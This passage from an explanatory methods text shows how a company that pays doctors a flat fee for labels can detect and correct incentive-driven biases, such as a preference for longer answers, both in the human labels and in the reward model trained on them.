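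Some methods, such as one described in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), also estimate each item's difficulty. Such a method would probably rate the 30 hard pairs as easy, because the hurried doctors agree on them. To find the bias, the company has to change the incentives or check the answers another way.

### Comparing expert averages

The company assigned the pairs at random, so each doctor's pairs should be about equally good on average. The doctors pass 65 percent of the answers they choose. With 200 answers each, chance alone would make their pass rates vary with a standard deviation of

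√(0.65 × 0.35 / 200) = 3.4 points

Suppose the actual standard deviation is 7.5 points. Variances add, so the real differences between doctors have a standard deviation of √(7.5² − 3.4²), or 6.7 points.

The test shows that the doctors apply different standards, but not whose standard is right, and it misses any bias they all share. The company could check whether doctors who depend on this work for most of their income pass more answers, though those doctors may differ in other ways.

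If the company assigned pairs at random only within each specialty, it should compare cardiologists with other cardiologists. *Leniency Designs* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár, 2025) makes the same kind of comparison among patent examiners within each art unit, and calls the result relative leniency.

### Relabelling by doctors on a salary

Next, the company has salaried doctors judge a random 1,000 of the pairs without seeing the first doctor's choice.

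| | Salaried doctor chose longer | Salaried doctor chose shorter |
|---|---|---|
| First doctor chose longer | 380 | 200 |
| First doctor chose shorter | 140 | 280 |

The two doctors disagree on 340 pairs. If noise were the only cause, about 170 would go in each direction. The actual split is 200 to 140, which gives a test statistic of (200 − 140)/√340, or 3.3. Chance would produce a gap that large about once in a thousand times. The doctors on the flat fee chose the longer answer 58 percent of the time, and the salaried ones 52 percent.

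If the salaried doctors are also better trained, pay may not be the cause of any difference in their labels, so the company should recruit both groups in the same way. It should also relabel a random sample, because relabelling just the disputed labels would correct errors in only one direction. Unlike the back-checks in Gujarat, this test misses any mistake that both groups make.

Some pairs may have no clear answer. When Zhai and colleagues could not settle an item in Humanity's Last Exam, they recorded the source of the uncertainty and the kind of specialist needed to resolve it. The company could do the same rather than force a verdict.

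### Randomising the pay

A cleaner test changes the terms for the same doctors. The company sends them new pairs, some for the flat fee and some for hourly pay, and decides at random which pairs come with which terms. The number of labels needed under each set of terms is

n = 2p(1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.842)² / d²

Here p is the usual rate and d is the change the company wants to detect. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5 percent, and the 0.842 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real change of size d. For a 5-point change in an approval rate near 50 percent, p is 0.5 and d is 0.05, so the company needs about 1,570 labels per group. A 2-point change would take about 9,800. The same calculation applies to how often experts choose the longer answer.

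The formula assumes that labels are independent, but labels from the same doctor tend to be similar. Suppose the company moved 25 of the doctors to hourly pay and left the other 25 on the flat fee. If doctors' underlying rates of choosing the longer answer have a standard deviation of 7 points, the company could reliably detect only a change of about 6 points or more, even with 200 labels from each doctor. Those 10,000 labels would be less useful than 3,140 from doctors who each work under both sets of terms, because comparing each doctor's labels under the two sets removes the lasting differences between doctors.

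Each of the 50 doctors judges 32 new pairs of answers for a flat fee and another 32 for hourly pay, which gives 1,600 labels under each payment method. If they choose the longer answer 58 percent of the time on the flat fee and 53 percent on hourly pay, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from 1.6 to 8.4 percentage points. This would be strong evidence that the flat fee causes some of the preference for longer answers.

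The experiment doesn't show whether hourly pay works by giving doctors more time or by making them feel better treated. The company could test these explanations separately by changing the deadline and the rate of pay independently. The experiment also can't detect the effect of incentives that are the same under both sets of terms, such as the hope of another contract.

### Changing only the length

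The company can test the effect of length alone by padding one answer in a pair, as Goldberg and colleagues padded conference reviews, and randomly showing some doctors the original pair and others the padded version. If doctors choose the answer 50 percent of the time in its original form and 57 percent of the time when it is padded, padding raises its chance of being chosen by 7 percentage points.

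The doctors may sincerely think longer answers are better, so this alone doesn't show that pay is responsible. The company can run the test under both the flat fee and hourly pay. If padding adds 7 points under the flat fee and 1 point under hourly pay, the fee explains most of the effect. But detecting a 5-point difference between two effects takes about 3,140 labels in each of four groups, four times as many in total as the simpler pay experiment.

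The company would probably use a language model to edit the answers, and language models often change more than they should. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) shows how misleading this can be. It tests whether starting a film review with a vowel affects a reward model's score, which it shouldn't. One review that started with a vowel was full of typos and scored −7.6. A language model rewrote it to start with a consonant but also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6, so the vowel seemed to lower the score by 2 points. When the language model rewrote the new version to start with a vowel again, the typos stayed fixed and the score was still −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect, which is zero.

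Rewriting twice is cheap (Reber and colleagues spent about $60 on 25,000 reviews), but it works only if the unwanted changes are the same in both directions and affect the score separately from the feature under test. These conditions may not hold for length, because a model that shortens an answer can drop facts that it doesn't restore when lengthening it again. A doctor should therefore check a sample of the edits. *DynaCF* (2026) adds an automatic check that rejects any edit that shares too few words with the original. The check is stricter for mathematics and code, where a small edit can make a correct answer wrong.

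Each edit tests one feature, so the company will miss any bias towards a feature it didn't think to edit.

### Scores just above the pass mark

Doctors must explain in writing any score below 70, so some may round up. The company can check its existing scores for this.

| Score | Number of answers | Expected from the outer two groups |
|---|---|---|
| 60–64 | 700 | 700 |
| 65–69 | 420 | 767 |
| 70–74 | 1,180 | 833 |
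| 75–79 | 900 | 900 |

The last column gives the values on a straight line from the first group to the last. Compared with that line, there are about 350 too few answers just below the pass mark and about 350 too many just above it. If rounding up explains this, it affected 3.5 percent of all answers.

Scores may also pile up at 70 because people like round numbers, so the company should check for similar piles at 60 and 80. Better still, it could move the pass mark to 75 for a random half of the doctors. If their pile-up moves to 75, the pass mark is the cause. But the test can't detect errors far from the pass mark, such as those of a doctor who gives every answer an 85 without reading it.

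### Checking answers by machine

Suppose 1,000 of the pairs ask for a drug dose that software can calculate. Exactly one answer in each pair is right, and the longer one is right half the time. The doctors choose correctly in 88 percent of pairs when the longer answer is right and in 72 percent when the shorter one is. Random slips would lower both figures equally, so the gap shows a preference for length. Since the doctors wrongly choose the longer answer in 28 percent of the pairs where the shorter one is right, they choose the longer answer in 58 percent of all pairs, instead of the correct 50 percent.

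If the dose questions are typical, the bias is 8 points. The relabelling measured only 6, because the salaried doctors also slightly favour longer answers. A mechanical check can reveal a bias that everyone shares, but not its cause. It is also weak evidence of bias on questions that software can't settle, since doctors may be more careful with calculations than with advice.

Unit tests can serve the same purpose for code, and proof checkers for mathematics. But code can pass its tests and still be unfit to merge, and a proof can pass the checker without proving the intended theorem. If the company waits for real outcomes instead, such as whether patients recover, it has the problem of selective labels, because nobody acts on the rejected answers and so their outcomes are never observed.

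The company can also use the dose questions to check how often the extra passes that lenient doctors give are wrong. It first sorts the doctors into a stricter and a more lenient half by their pass rates on the other 9,000 pairs. Suppose that, out of every 100 dose answers, the stricter half passes 60, of which 6 are wrong, and the lenient half passes 70, of which 9.8 are wrong. The 10 extra passes include 3.8 errors, so 38 percent of them are wrong, compared with 10 percent of the stricter half's passes.

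Sorting the doctors by the dose questions themselves would hide much of this. Each doctor has only about 20 dose questions, so some would look lenient just because they happened to be given good answers. By Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues' rule of thumb for this problem, the estimate would drop from 38 percent to roughly 20 percent.

The calculation also assumes that the lenient doctors are more lenient on all kinds of answers, but a doctor could be lenient on answers about medication and strict on answers about surgery. In *A Sharp Test for the Judge Leniency Design*, Coulibaly, Hsu and colleagues (2024) used court data to test the assumptions behind such comparisons and rejected them for robbery, drug selling and drug possession.

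The table shows which biases each test can reveal.

| Test | Differences between experts | Bias they share because of pay | Bias they share for other reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dawid–Skene | Yes, if errors are independent | No | No |
| Expert averages | Yes | No | No |
| Relabelling on other terms | Only with many labels per expert | Yes, unless the new terms cause it too | Only if the relabellers don't share it |
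| Randomised pay or time | No | Yes, the part that changes with the terms | No |
| Editing a feature | Only with many labels per expert | Yes, for that feature, if the terms vary too | Yes, for that feature |
| Pile-up at a pass mark | Only with many scores per expert | Only near the mark | No |
| Mechanical check | Yes, on checkable items | Yes, on checkable items, but not the cause | Yes, on checkable items, but not the cause |

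### Testing the reward model

Training on these labels may weaken or strengthen the doctors' bias, so the company should also score the edited answers with its reward model. The standard preference formula converts a difference in reward into a probability, which the company can compare with the doctors' rate. If padding raises the reward by 0.28, the probability that a padded answer is preferred to an equally good unpadded one is 57 percent, which matches the doctors. If padding raises the reward by 0.8, the probability is 69 percent, and the model's bias is stronger than the doctors'.

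Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, ran a test like this on four reward models. They used a language model to exaggerate one feature of an answer at a time, and had people judge 100 of the resulting pairs for each feature. When the edit turned prose into a list, people and reward models both tended to prefer the list and disagreed on only about 15 percent of pairs. When the edit added jargon or made the answer vaguer, the models disagreed with the majority human judgement on more than half of the pairs.

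There are four possible combinations.

| | Reward model favours padding | Reward model doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Experts favour padding** | The model probably learned the bias from the labels. Fix the labels and retrain. | The bias is in the labels, but this model hasn't learned it. A model trained on more of them still might. |
| **Experts don't** | The model exaggerated a weak pattern in the labels or got the preference elsewhere. Changing the experts' pay is unlikely to fix it. | There is no sign of this bias, but there may be others. |

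If both favour a feature, it could still be a good one. Many readers find lists easier to use, for example. The pay experiment helps to check this, because a preference that disappears under hourly pay is probably not a considered view of quality.

If the model favours a feature and the human judges in the test don't, the training labels may still be biased towards it. Bharadwaj and colleagues collected new human judgments for their test, but the reward models had learned from existing datasets. In a sample of that training data, when only one of two answers contained jargon, labellers had chosen that answer 54.4 percent of the time. A slight preference in the labels may have become a strong one in the models. The company should therefore run the test with its original doctors on their original terms.

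A "doesn't favour" result may also come from a small sample. With 100 judgments, the margin of error is about 10 points either way, so a 7-point preference could easily go unnoticed.

When the problem is in the model, the company can add edited pairs to the training data and mark the exaggerated version as worse. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this, and the average disagreement between models and people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) also describes training on edited answers, but states that the edits only approximate a change in a single feature. Such training can also overcorrect. Reber and colleagues tested a reward model that its makers had designed to ignore length, among other things, and found that it may have learned to penalise complexity.

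### Changing the pay

If the pay experiment finds an effect, changing the pay is the most direct remedy, but it is expensive. If a careful comparison takes 15 minutes and a doctor costs $100 an hour, each label costs $25 instead of $5, and the dataset costs $250,000 instead of $50,000. The original budget would buy only 2,000 labels. That may still be the better purchase, because buying more labels at the flat fee would not reduce the bias.

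*Counting on Consensus* (2026) criticises flat rates because they reward speed and can leave careful people with very low hourly earnings. It recommends hourly rates based on how long the work actually takes, with more pay for complex items. But if the company times doctors while they are on the flat fee, it will be timing hurried work.

The main objection to hourly pay is that it removes a reason to rush without adding a reason to be careful. A doctor who daydreams for 15 minutes earns the same as one who spends that time checking every claim, so the company would still need planted items or some other check on quality.

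### Adjusting for each expert's leniency

The company can also subtract each doctor's relative leniency from that doctor's scores. If the company assigned the pairs at random, this takes almost no extra work and makes scores from different doctors more comparable. It would not affect the doctors' choices between answers, because a doctor's general leniency cancels out when comparing two answers.

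Adjusting each doctor's scores towards the group's average works well for differences between experts but poorly for incentive bias, because a shared incentive biases the average itself. Suppose the right pass rate is 55 percent and the group passes 65 percent. A careful doctor who passes 55 percent looks 10 points too strict, and the adjustment makes that doctor's scores less accurate.

### Mixing experts with opposed interests

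Another option is to balance one bias with another. Suppose the company pays a second group of doctors a bonus for each error they find. Longer answers contain more to criticise, so these doctors choose them 4 points too rarely, while the doctors on the flat fee choose them 8 points too often. If a third of the labels come from the flat-fee doctors and two-thirds from the others, the biases cancel:

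⅓ × 8 − ⅔ × 4 = 0

An equal mix would leave a bias of 2 points. If the company gets one label from each group for every pair, it pays for at least twice as many labels.

To find the right mix of the two groups, the company has to know the size of both biases, and if it knows that, it can correct for them directly. A mix that cancels the bias for length may also leave one for jargon or confident wording. Mixing is therefore the weakest of the four remedies, unless the company already has two groups with opposite biases and a way to measure those biases.

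When experts judge their own rivals, it may be better to remove the conflict than to balance it. Stelmakh and colleagues describe impartial rules, under which a reviewer's ranking doesn't affect the final position of their own work. However, these rules use the rankings less efficiently, and reviewers may put in less effort.

### Recording the conditions of labelling

For each label, the company should record the terms of pay, the time the doctor took, the tools the doctor used and how the company assigned the pair. The main drawbacks are the cost of software and the loss of some of the doctors' privacy. Recording doesn't remove bias by itself, and doctors who know the company is timing them can leave a page open while they do something else.

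If the company changes the fee next year and hasn't recorded which labels came before the change, it can't compare the labels from before and after. Recording the terms of pay for each label also allows another correction, provided the company varied the pay at random. It can give the reward model those terms as an extra input during training, then have it score every answer as if a doctor on hourly pay had judged it. The model would still learn what the cheap labels have in common with the careful ones, but its scores would keep any bias that remains under hourly pay.
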